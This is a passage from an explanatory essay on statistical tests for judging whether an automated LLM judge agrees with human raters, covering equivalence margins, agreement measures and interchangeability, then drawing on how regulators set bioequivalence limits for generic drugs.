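For more complicated data, researchers often use a bootstrap. They randomly draw a new sample of items from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this thousands of times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. They must keep each item's human and judge labels together and, if items are related, draw whole groups. The method also works for kappa and alpha, whose standard errors are hard to calculate. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* used a paired bootstrap for the inconclusive comparisons described earlier. It also tested whether shortening the list of token probabilities that a model returns affects a measure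 of the model's calibration. The difference was at most 0.00006, well within the margin of 0.02, so this comparison did show equivalence.

A bootstrap can't account for errors that never occurred in the sample. If a safety grader catches all 30 harmful items in a test set, every resample of those items will also show a sensitivity of 100%, and the bootstrap interval will have no width. An exact calculation shows that the true sensitivity could still be as low as about 90%.

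None of these methods can make up for poor human labels. With the tired raters of the previous section, whose discordant items split 110 to 118, the 90% interval would run from about −3.3 to 1.7 points, so a judge that failed a 5-point margin against careful raters would now pass. Reversing the null hypothesis stops small samples from helping the judge, but careless labelling can still help it. The European Medicines Agency warns that such flaws can make two treatments look more similar than they are. Lakens sees no full statistical solution and recommends that anyone who doubts a finding of equivalence repeat the study independently.

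### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the gap lies within the margin, which neither a p-value nor a confidence interval provides. Researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed about the gap before the study, and update it with the data. They can then add up the probability that falls inside the margin.

If every gap is about equally plausible before the study, the 1,000-item study gives a 99.9% probability that the gap is under 10 points and a 21% probability that it is under 5. The original 100-item study, with its 11 to 5 split, gives about an 84% probability that the gap is under 10 points. That figure is more informative than calling the study inconclusive, but it would still be a weak basis for replacing human raters.

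Some researchers instead calculate a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In its common form, it compares a gap of exactly zero with a range of other gaps, so it doesn't directly show whether the gap is small enough to accept. The result can also depend heavily on the range chosen. Lakens regards Bayesian and conventional tests as complementary and suggests reporting both. Researchers who use Bayesian methods still have to choose a margin, and they also have to defend a prior.

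### Two tests on the same ratings

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test in a study of whether automated judges change their scores when an answer's presentation changes but its content doesn't. The study had to show that the altered answers were as good as the originals, so three people compared each altered answer with its original on four aspects of quality, using a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. They rated 250 pairs that differed in length and 250 that differed in tone.

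Xu and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each pair and ran an ordinary t-test. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3. The closest to a significant difference was the overall quality of answers with altered length, which averaged 2.94 (p = 0.086). They noted that the lack of significant differences was not evidence of equivalence, so they also ran TOST with a margin of 0.30 points, set in advance, and all eight averages passed.

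The 90% interval for the closest case runs from about 0.12 points below equal quality to just below it, so the result would have held even with a margin less than half as wide. This is reassuring, because 0.30 is not obviously a small margin. An average drop of that size could mean that nearly a third of the altered answers were one point worse. Xu and colleagues justify the margin as less than a tenth of the scale, but that is little evidence of how much a reader would notice.

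In the same test, people again rated answers with an added note or citation marker as equivalent to the originals. But one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, scored answers an average of 1.56 points lower on a ten-point scale when a note said that most earlier reviewers had disliked them. Without the equivalence test, someone could have argued that the judge was reacting to a real loss of quality. The test compared altered answers with original ones, so it doesn't show that the judge agrees with people, and here it helped show that the judge disagreed with them.

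### Margins set before and after the data

Any study can "show equivalence" if the researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, because they can pick one slightly larger than the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, calculated margins this way but did not claim equivalence. They studied the effect of replacing a model used as a judge with a newer version. In one experiment, they tested whether giving both versions the same facts about each research proposal would bring their scores closer together. The gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations. The 90% interval ended at 0.143, so they reported that the data excluded effects of that size or larger. They call such figures exclusion bounds because they took them from the data and had not decided beforehand what effect would matter. For a smaller experiment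 with 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427, and they called the result inconclusive.

An exclusion bound is useful because readers can compare it with their own margin. It is misleading only if someone presents it as a test that the judge could have failed. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting a margin after a trial, because it is hard to show convincingly that the results didn't influence the choice.

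A margin fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis should use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect as the margin. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. He argues that a very wide margin at least makes it obvious how little a small study can rule out. The European Medicines Agency takes the opposite view for medicines. It says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out a harmful difference, the company should admit this rather than adopt an arbitrary margin that it can meet. The agency's position seems better for an automated judge that will replace human raters, because the margin should depend on how many errors the judge's users can tolerate. Lakens's rule would base it on how many labels the researchers could afford. With 150 items, 16% of them discordant, that would give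 a margin of almost 10 points.

A third approach is to fix a formula in advance and use it to calculate the margin from the data. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* multiplies the natural variation among human annotators by a fraction that the researchers choose, such as 0.5 or 0.8. Omar and colleagues allow the judge to increase disagreement by 10%, a figure they chose using simulations. If three raters have an alpha of 0.90, the judge may lower it by 0.01, and if they have an alpha of 0.20, by 0.08. Letting the margin grow with human disagreement avoids holding a judge to a standard that people don't meet, but it also makes the test easier to pass when raters are confused or careless. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labelled items at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

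## What it means for a judge to agree with people

A margin limits the difference in one quantity, such as a pass rate or an agreement rate, so researchers have to choose the quantity before they can choose the margin. "The judge agrees with people" could mean any of four things:

1. On average, the judge gives the same score as people, or passes the same share of items.
2. The judge gives each item the label that people give it.
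3. Replacing one human rater with the judge changes agreement no more than replacing that rater with another person would.
4. The judge's labels lead to the same decision as human labels, such as which model ranks first or whether a model is safe enough to release.

A study can establish one of these claims while the others are false.

### Equal rates without a single shared flag

Suppose people and a judge each flag 100 of 1,000 outputs as harmful, but they have no flagged output in common.

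| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge: harmless | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human raters each flag 10% of the 1,000 outputs as harmful, so the gap between their rates is zero. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −2.3 to 2.3 points, so TOST would show equivalence with a margin of only 3 points. Yet the judge misses every output that the people flagged. Percentage agreement is still 80%, because both left the same 800 outputs unflagged. Two raters who each flagged 10% at random would agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

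The two kinds of discordant item explain the result:

gap in flag rates = (flagged only by people − flagged only by the judge) / all items

disagreement = (flagged only by people + flagged only by the judge) / all items

The difference between a judge's flag rate and people's can't be larger than the share of items they label differently, because opposite errors cancel in the flag rate but each one counts as a disagreement. If a judge gives the same label as people on 98% of items, its flag rate is within 2 points of theirs. But a judge with the same flag rate as people can still disagree with them on a large share of items.

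A judge's errors cancel only at a particular rate of harm, so they can mislead even someone who only wants to know how often a model produces harmful outputs. A more realistic judge might catch 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 2.2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, the judge flags 8% of all outputs correctly and about 2% wrongly, which gives the right total. With the same error rates, it will report about 3% for a model whose true rate is 1%, and about 26% for a model whose true rate is 30%. If the judge and the human raters report equal rates in a validation study, that is good evidence that the judge will report the right rate only for models with a similar rate of harm.

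### Why correlation is not agreement

When a judge gives numerical scores, researchers often report the correlation between its scores and people's. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected to the same practice in medicine. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it is perfect for any line that slopes upward. A judge that scores every answer two points lower than people do therefore correlates perfectly with them, even though it never gives the same score.

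Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. Bland and Altman used two meters to measure how fast 17 people could breathe out, and the two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.94. Among people with readings below 500 litres per minute it was 0.88, and among those with higher readings it was 0.90. The meters can't agree worse in both halves than in the whole group. The correlation was higher overall because readings varied more across the whole group. In the same way, a test set that mixes excellent answers with nonsense will raise a judge's correlation with human raters, even if the judge can't tell apart two answers of similar quality.

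Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences themselves. They subtract one reading from the other for each person and calculate:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between these limits. For the two meters, the mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation was 38.8. Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 up to 2 and got limits of about −80 and 76, which they considered unacceptable for treating patients.

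A test of the average would have given a much more favourable result. The 90% interval for the mean difference runs from about −19 to 14, so the meters would count as equivalent under TOST with a margin of 20 litres per minute. Measuring more people would shrink this interval towards a single point. It would make the limits of agreement more certain but would not shrink them in the same way, because they describe how far apart two individual readings can be. With 17 people, the 95% interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45.

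Bland and Altman gave another example, in which two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood had limits of agreement of −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points. They were confident that the new method could replace the old one. They wrote that how far apart two readings can safely be is a matter of judgment.

Limits of agreement suit a judge that scores from 0 to 100. On a five-point scale, the differences take only a few values and a normal distribution fits them badly, so it is simpler to report how often the judge and a person differ by two points or more. Li and colleagues prefer the intraclass correlation coefficient, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another, though it still rises when the items are more varied. In their study, the twelve people formed a highly reliable panel and so did the six models, but the two panels agreed less well with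 each other, so consistency within each group is not evidence that the groups agree.

### Swapping one rater for another

Variation in human ratings limits how well any judge can agree with them. As Bland and Altman point out, if the old method gives variable readings, even a perfect new method will not agree with it. Demanding 95% agreement from a judge would be unreasonable if two people agree on only 70% of the same items.

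Radiologists have a test for this situation, which they call interchangeability. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend it when no surgery or laboratory result can settle what a scan really shows. Researchers measure how often two readers agree when both use the old method, then how often they agree when one of them uses the new method. For findings that fall into categories, the difference is called the individual equivalence index:

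index = agreement (old method, old method) − agreement (old method, new method)

The methods are interchangeable if the upper end of the index's confidence interval is below a margin fixed in advance. This is a non-inferiority test on agreement.

Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) used it in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* to test whether a shorter set of spinal scans could replace the standard one. Three radiologists read both sets for 50 patients, and the margin was 5 percentage points. For wear at the edges of the vertebrae, two radiologists agreed 66.5% of the time when both used the standard scans and 67.3% of the time when one used the shorter set. Across all eight kinds of finding, the upper end of the interval never exceeded 1.4 points, so the shorter set passed. Some kappas between radiologists were as low as 0.25 even when both used the standard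 scans, so a fixed threshold for kappa would have rejected the shorter set because of disagreements that already existed.

For measurements, the index uses squared differences:

index = mean squared difference (old, new) − mean squared difference (old, old)

Handa, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index in Children*, had four doctors measure the angle of the hip socket on two kinds of X-ray. The index was 14.4 − 10.1, or 4.3. Its square root was 2.07 degrees, with an upper confidence bound of 2.34 degrees, below the margin of 3. A typical disagreement rose by much less than 2.07 degrees, from about 3.2 to 3.8 degrees (the square roots of 10.1 and 14.4).

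In a test of an automated judge, human raters serve as the old method and the judge as the new one. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* similarly compares AI software with three doctors, using an equivalence index and limits of agreement. Several tests designed for language models are also based on replacing one rater.

The index still needs a margin. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* (2026) compared an AI model's agreement with senior radiologists to the agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists. The difference was not significant (p = 0.074), but that does not establish interchangeability.

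Interchangeability can also be too easy to show when one label is rare. Suppose two people each flag 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 60 of the outputs they flag are the same. They agree on 92% of the outputs. A judge that never flags anything agrees with each of them on 90%. The index is 2 points and the upper end of its 95% interval is just under 4, so this useless judge passes with a margin of 5 points. The spinal study has the same weakness. The radiologists reported spondylolysis, a defect in a vertebra, at fewer than 1% of the places they examined, so scans that showed none of these defects would have passed too. Zanchi and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing how often each set of scans led to each finding.

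Calculating the index from kappa would expose the judge that never flags anything, because the two people have a kappa of 0.56 with each other and the judge has a kappa of zero with both. Omoumi and Obuchowski require the new method to produce similar types of disagreement as well as a similar number. For a safety grader, that means counting misses and false alarms separately.

### Reaching the same decision

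A judge may disagree with people on many items without changing the decisions based on the results. Suppose people pass 80% of chatbot A's answers and 78% of chatbot B's. A strict judge passes 70% and 68%. It would fail an equivalence test on pass rates with a margin of 5 points, but it ranks the chatbots in the same order as people do. Another judge passes 77% of A's answers and 81% of B's. Its average over both chatbots is 79%, the same as people's, but it ranks B first.

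For rankings, the quantity to test is the difference between two differences:

ranking bias = (judge's rate for A − judge's rate for B) − (human rate for A − human rate for B)

This is zero for the strict judge and −6 points for the other one. A judge that favours answers in its own style could have a large ranking bias even if its average over many models is perfect.

Whether a judge's error changes a threshold-based decision depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If a company releases only models with a harm rate below 5%, a judge that reports 5.2% when people find 4.8% changes the decision, while a larger error, such as reporting 3% when people find 1%, does not. A judge that led to the right decision on ten earlier models may have done so because none of them was near the threshold. Ten models is also a small sample, however many outputs the researchers labelled for each.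 Even if all ten decisions were correct, the true rate of correct decisions could be as low as 74%.

### Items with more than one defensible label

All these comparisons take the human labels as fixed. But researchers often reduce several people's votes to a majority label, which is the same whether five people out of five chose it or only three. A vote can also hide a rater's own doubt, because a rater who thinks either label is reasonable still has to pick one.

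Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what this does to the choice of a judge. They call it rating indeterminacy when an item has more than one label that a rater could reasonably give. In a forced-choice task, the rater picks one label. In a response-set task, the rater picks every label that seems reasonable. For a question such as whether a comment is toxic, the two are related as follows:

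share who accept "toxic" = share who choose "toxic" + β × share who choose "not toxic"

Here β is the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If 40% of people choose "toxic" and β is 0.3, then 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 58%, would accept that label. If a website's policy is to remove any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic, it should remove this one, even though the majority label is "not toxic". Forced choices alone don't reveal β, so very different opinions can produce the same votes. A judge and a group of people may also find the same labels reasonable and still choose differently when they must pick one.

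An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes experiments on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The researchers sampled each model's answers ten times per item in both formats. The models resolved doubt in very different ways, with β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated whether summaries were fluent.

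Guerdan and colleagues then used common measures of agreement, including percentage agreement, kappa and alpha, to choose the best judge for each task. They tested each chosen judge on two jobs: removing the same outputs as people would, and estimating how many outputs have some property. On the fluency task, using a measure that compares the distributions of forced-choice labels led them to choose GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many summaries were fluent. That choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. In the final version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by standard methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

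These numbers show how badly the choice of a judge can go wrong, but not how often it does. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets by trying a range of values for β. They also assumed that β was the same for every item in a task, which seems unlikely because some items are much more ambiguous than others. The models are now old, but a newer judge could still resolve doubtful cases differently from people.

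The easiest remedy is to write better instructions. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, so that unsure raters don't have to guess what to do. For a safety grader, the instructions could say that doubtful outputs count as harmful. If the task can't be made clearer, researchers can collect response sets and compare the share of people who accept each label with the judge's figure. This takes raters more effort, but they don't have to do it for every item. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings in both formats were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete information.

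### Which people, and what if they are wrong?

"People" may be crowd workers hired online, graduate students or specialists, and a judge that matches one group may not match another. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their fields. Language models agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Szymanski and colleagues argue that ordinary users may not notice inaccurate advice or know which dietary restrictions matter. If so, a judge could agree well with crowd workers on nutrition because both overlook the same mistakes. Interpreting the 68% also requires knowing how often two dietitians agree with each other.

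Similar agreement rates can mean different things for different groups. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists of Varying Experience Levels in Singapore* (2025), AI software agreed with consultants on 84% of readings and with junior residents on 81%. The software was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of its disagreements with junior residents. Anyone claiming non-inferiority also has to name the people the AI was compared with. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology Cases* (2023), which included 204 radiologists, found that AI was non-inferior to the least experienced of them at reading mammograms, although radiologists as a whole were more accurate.

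Matching people is the wrong goal if they are often mistaken and there is another way to find the right answer. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), radiologists reading X-rays detected a dangerous bowel obstruction in 50% of the children who had it, so a model that matched them would have missed the other half. The AI model detected 82% of the cases and had fewer false alarms.

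A test of agreement may reject the better reader. *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks* (2022) compares how well an AI model and two radiologists distinguished broken noses from unbroken ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 and the radiologists 0.80 and 0.75. The radiologists had a kappa of 0.67 with each other, but the model's kappa with them was only 0.28 to 0.41. The model would probably have failed a test of interchangeability, despite having the highest score. If people are right 85% of the time, a judge that is always right agrees with them 85% of the time, while a judge that copies all their answers, including the mistakes, agrees with them 100% of the time.

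When someone can verify the answer, researchers should therefore compare both the judge and the human raters with the verified answer, and test whether the judge is less accurate by more than the margin. How helpful or offensive a text is can't be verified this way, because these qualities depend on what people think of it. Researchers can still get more careful opinions by giving raters more time or letting them discuss difficult cases, but it isn't always clear which opinion is better. When Zheng and colleagues' raters were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasoning, they may have noticed a mistake or just given in to a confident explanation.

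Whether an output breaks a written safety rule is somewhere in between. Experts can study the rule and settle disputed cases, and their final labels can serve as the standard for both the judge and the ordinary raters. Measured against those labels, a judge can do better than a typical rater, which would be impossible if every disagreement with that rater counted as the judge's error.

The quantity to test depends on what people will use the judge for:

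| Use of the judge | Quantity to test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often a model does something | Judge's rate minus human rate, for models with both low and high rates | Equivalence |
| Scoring individual answers | Difference between judge and human scores on each answer | Limits of agreement within the margin |
| Flagging or removing individual outputs | Sensitivity and specificity | Non-inferiority on both |
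| Replacing one rater on a panel | Human-human agreement minus judge-human agreement | Non-inferiority |
| Ranking models | Judge's difference between two models minus people's difference | Equivalence |
| Deciding whether a model crosses a threshold | Judge's rate minus human rate, for models near the threshold | Equivalence, or non-inferiority if only leniency is dangerous |
| Labelling items with several defensible labels | Share of people who accept each label minus the judge's figure | Equivalence |
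| Checking answers that someone can verify | Judge's accuracy minus human accuracy | Non-inferiority |

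## How limits for generic drugs are set

Once researchers have decided which quantity to test, they need a margin for it. Drug regulators have used such a margin for generic medicines for decades. A company that wants to sell a generic doesn't have to repeat the original's clinical trials, but it must show that the two products are bioequivalent, meaning they deliver nearly the same amount of the drug into the blood at nearly the same rate.

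US law, as quoted in the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), requires that the rate and extent of a generic drug's absorption "do not show a significant difference" from those of the original drug. In statistical terms, that phrase describes the kind of test the FDA dropped in 1992 in favour of two one-sided tests.

### The standard study

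Most studies use a crossover design, in which each healthy volunteer takes both the generic and the original, in random order. As with paired labels, this removes the differences between people from the comparison. The researchers wait between doses until the drug has left the body, and they usually take 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose. In some studies the volunteers first eat a fatty breakfast, because food can change how the body absorbs a drug.

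The samples trace a curve of concentration over time. Its peak, called Cmax, reflects how fast the drug arrives. The area under it, called AUC, reflects how much arrives. Researchers take the logarithm of each person's AUC and Cmax and calculate:

log difference = mean of ln(generic) − mean of ln(original)

ratio of geometric means = exp(log difference)

They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the log difference and convert its ends to ratios. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80.00% and 125.00% for both AUC and Cmax. The FDA rounds to two decimal places, so a lower end of 79.99% fails.

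Because the whole interval has to fit within the limits, a generic whose average is near one of them will rarely pass, so generics on sale don't routinely deliver 20% less or 25% more of the drug. How near the average can be depends on the number of volunteers and on how much exposure varies when the same person takes the same product twice. With 30% within-person variability and 38 people, the observed ratio has to fall between about 90% and 112%. In *Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach for Highly Variable Generic Drug*, Davit, Chen and colleagues (2012) calculate that such a study needs 32 people for an 80% chance of passing if the products are identical on average, and 68 if the generic delivers 10% more.

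### Why 80% and 125%

The limits look lopsided because they apply to a ratio. If one product delivers 80 units and the other 100, the ratio is 80% or 125%, depending on which product goes on top. On the log scale the two limits are equally far from zero:

ln(0.80) = −0.223

ln(1.25) = +0.223

Limits of 80% and 120% would be lopsided, because the result would depend on which drug was the baseline. A generic that delivered 122% as much as the original would be outside the limits, but the original would deliver 82% as much as the generic, which is inside them. In 1991, an FDA advisory committee recommended comparing ratios instead of differences, according to *New guidance on Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (Mahmoud, 2022), a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists.

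The 20% figure comes from the FDA's earlier power rule, which BEBAC dates to 1972. When the agency changed its method in 1992, it kept the number and expressed it as a ratio. In a footnote to *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022 draft, since finalized), the FDA explains the limits as "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should not reach the market. The footnote cites no trial in which patients did worse with a 21% change in exposure than with a 19% change.

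The effect of a 20% change in exposure depends on the drug, so clinical evidence could hardly have produced one number for so many medicines. Davit and colleagues recount that in 2004 the FDA's outside advisers criticized an "undue reliance" on the 80–125% limits for all products. The 20% is best understood as a convention that doctors and statisticians found reasonable and regulators have kept. It has since spread well beyond the United States. The forum post *ICH M13A* quotes the same limits from the draft of M13A, an international guideline for ordinary tablets and capsules. The final guideline took effect in the European Union in January 2025, according to EMA's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024).

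A fixed convention prevents companies from choosing a margin that suits their own data. But it gives no reason to think 20% is right for anything else, and regulators use different limits for two groups of drugs.

### Tighter limits for drugs such as warfarin

A drug has a narrow therapeutic index if a small change in dose or blood concentration can make treatment fail or cause serious harm. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is a standard example because too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause bleeding. In its *Draft Guidance on Warfarin Sodium* (2026), the FDA notes that doctors monitor warfarin's effects and adjust the dose in steps of 10% to 25%. A generic that delivered 20% less than the original could cancel out a dose increase.

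The simplest way to tighten the limits is to allow a difference of 10% instead of 20%. The lower limit becomes 90.00% and the upper one 1 / 0.90, or 111.11%. Suppose a study finds a ratio of 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.88 to 1.03:

| Limits | Lower end (88%) | Upper end (103%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.00% to 125.00% | Inside | Inside | Pass |
| 90.00% to 111.11% | Outside | Inside | Fail |

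The observed ratio of 95% is within both sets of limits. The generic fails the tighter limits because the study hasn't ruled out a true ratio of 88% or 89%. If the observed ratio stayed at 95%, a study with about twice as many volunteers would narrow the confidence interval enough for the generic to pass.

The FDA does not apply 90.00% to 111.11% as fixed limits. It adjusts them to the original's variability, using a formula that Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, sets out:

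largest acceptable log difference = ln(1 / 0.9) × σ / 0.10

Here σ is the within-person standard deviation of log exposure to the original. At low values it nearly equals the percentage variability, so a σ of 0.10 means about 10% variability, and the limits are then 90.00% and 111.11%. They tighten to about 95% and 105% when σ is 0.05, and loosen to 81% and 123% when it is 0.20. They can't loosen much further, because the generic must also pass the ordinary test.

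A generic could match the original's average but deliver too much one day and too little the next, so the company must also show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's. Researchers measure both standard deviations by giving each volunteer each product twice. The FDA kept this design when it revised its warfarin guidance in May 2026. Other regulators use somewhat different criteria, as Anim Anno, Mina and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis on the Impact of U.S. FDA's Narrow Therapeutic Index Bioequivalence Criteria*.

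### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

Regulators call a drug highly variable if its within-person variability is 30% or more. Davit and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the generics the FDA reviewed from 2003 to 2005 were highly variable. The ordinary test needs many participants for such drugs. At 60% variability, a two-period crossover study needs 108 people even if the products are identical on average, and 236 if the generic delivers 10% more. A study of modest size might fail to show bioequivalence even if it compared the original drug with itself.

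Since 2009, companies applying for approval have had to send the FDA their failed studies as well as their successful ones. Davit and colleagues found that highly variable drugs accounted for 92 of the first 205 failures, or 45%, which was more than twice their share of applications. The 92 studies belonged to 45 applications. In 41 of these, the company later passed by enrolling more people, and it changed the product in only one. This suggests that small samples caused most of the failures. But the FDA sees failed studies only when a company later applies, so the count leaves out generics that companies gave up on, some of which may have been poor copies.

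The FDA's solution is to widen the limits in proportion to the original's variability:

largest acceptable log difference = ln(1.25) × σ / 0.25

The agency applies this formula to AUC or Cmax only if the study's estimate of σ is at least 0.294, which corresponds to 30% variability. Otherwise the ordinary limits apply. The European Medicines Agency has allowed wider limits since 2010, but only for Cmax, and its formula gives a smaller increase:

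largest acceptable log difference = 0.760 × σ

The European limits stop widening when variability reaches 50%. With these formulas, the limits are:

| Within-person variability of the original | FDA, AUC and Cmax | European Medicines Agency, Cmax only |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.9% to 130.0% | 80.00% to 125.00% |
| 40% | 70.9% to 141.0% | 74.62% to 134.02% |
| 50% | 65.6% to 152.4% | 69.84% to 143.19% |
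| 60% | 61.0% to 164.0% | 69.84% to 143.19% |

The FDA doesn't cap how wide its limits can be, but both agencies also require the observed ratio to fall between 80% and 125%. Davit and colleagues describe a study of 43 people in which the generic's Cmax was 119% of the original's, with a 90% interval from 100.5% to 133.3%. The generic would have failed under the ordinary rule. But the original was so variable, with a σ of 0.61, that the scaled limits ran from about 58% to 173%. The generic passed and the FDA approved it, although the interval excluded 100%.

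### The objection to scaled limits

It seems perverse to make the test easier to pass because the original drug varies. Patients gain nothing from that variability, and a generic that delivers 30% more of the drug still delivers 30% more, however much the original varies.

Regulators reply that the original drug's clinical trials have already tested the effects of variability. People in those trials had very different blood levels from one dose to the next, and the drug was still safe and effective. Schuirmann credits this argument to the pharmacologist Leslie Benet, who concluded that highly variable drugs must have a wide range of safe and effective concentrations. The argument also explains why limits should be tighter for drugs like warfarin, whose blood levels usually vary little within a person.

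This reply is reasonable but incomplete. When a patient's exposure varies from dose to dose, the highs and lows partly cancel out over a course of treatment, whereas a generic with a higher average raises exposure throughout. Trials in which patients tolerated dose-to-dose variation are therefore weaker evidence that they would tolerate a higher average.

The requirement on the observed ratio is meant to limit such shifts. Davit and colleagues hoped it would give doctors and patients more confidence, while the forum post *RSABE* calls it "statistically not justified, but entirely political". Above about 50% to 60% variability, it becomes harder to meet than the scaled limits. But the observed ratio is only an estimate, so it can fall below 125% by chance. One company failed because its observed ratios for AUC and Cmax were all above 125%. It then passed with a second study of the same product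 that had no more volunteers than the first.

Other safeguards are intended to ensure that only variability in the original drug widens the limits. An ordinary crossover study can't isolate that variability, because its leftover variation may also come from an inconsistent generic or from people who respond differently to the two products. Schuirmann points out that only variation in the original implies a wide safe range. The FDA therefore requires researchers to give each volunteer the original at least twice. It also recommends at least 24 volunteers and requires the company to state in its protocol that it intends to use scaled limits.

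Poor laboratory work could still make the original drug look more variable than it is, much as careless raters can widen an automated judge's margin if that margin depends on how much the raters disagree. The FDA tells companies to make sure extreme values haven't inflated the estimate of variability, and its reviewers can compare it with what they already know about the drug.

Critics and the FDA also disagree about the risk of approving a bad generic. The pharmacologists Endrenyi and Tothfalusi calculated that this risk is well above 5% for drugs with a σ between about 0.25 and 0.294. They counted any generic with a true ratio outside 80% to 125% as bad, while the FDA counts only those outside the scaled limits. For a σ just below 0.294, the agency simulated a million studies of a generic exactly at the scaled limit of 130%, and 4.6% of the studies passed. Both calculations can be right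 because they define a bad generic differently, and more simulations can't settle which definition to use.

### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

The usual test, for average bioequivalence, compares only the two products' average exposures. Suppose half of all patients absorb 50% more from a generic than from the original, and the other half absorb a third less. The ratio of geometric means is √(1.5 × 0.667), or 100%, so the generic would pass with enough volunteers. Yet every patient who switched would get a very different amount of the drug.

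Statisticians have developed two stricter ideas of bioequivalence. Population bioequivalence compares the spread of exposure across all patients as well as the average. Individual bioequivalence compares what happens within each person, so it suits the question of whether someone can safely switch products. The criteria are:

population: (gap² + total variance of generic − total variance of original) / total variance of original < limit

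individual: (gap² + D + within-person variance of generic − within-person variance of original) / within-person variance of original < limit

The gap is the difference in mean log exposure. D measures how much the difference between the two products varies from person to person. In the example, the gap is zero, but D is (ln 1.5)², about 0.16, which is large enough to reveal the problem. Awkwardly, under both criteria a generic can make up for a larger gap in the averages by being less variable than the original.

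The FDA introduced both approaches in its 2001 guidance. From 1999 to 2001 it had asked companies to try individual bioequivalence on products that release a drug slowly or after a delay, where it thought differences between people were most likely. Davit and colleagues report that the data showed no clinically significant differences of this kind, so the agency dropped the plan to require the test everywhere. This finding is more persuasive because the FDA chose the products it most suspected. The studies could still have missed such differences, and Davit and colleagues don't report how large a difference they could have detected.

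Regulators also had practical reasons to prefer averages. Testing individual bioequivalence requires volunteers to take at least one product more than once, and the average test gives a result that doctors can read as a percentage. By 2022 the FDA no longer used individual bioequivalence in its decisions, and it used population bioequivalence mainly for certain laboratory comparisons. Its final guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), still covers the population method. Scaled limits began as part of individual bioequivalence. In 2001, as the FDA was abandoning that approach, its advisers suggested applying the scaling to averages alone.

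## How non-inferiority margins are derived from a drug's known benefit

Regulators can judge a generic by comparing its blood levels with the original's, using a fixed range of 80% to 125%, because both contain the same drug. A company with a new drug has to show that the drug helps patients, and the simplest way is to compare it with a placebo. But if an existing treatment prevents deaths or strokes, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so the company runs a non-inferiority trial against the existing treatment instead.

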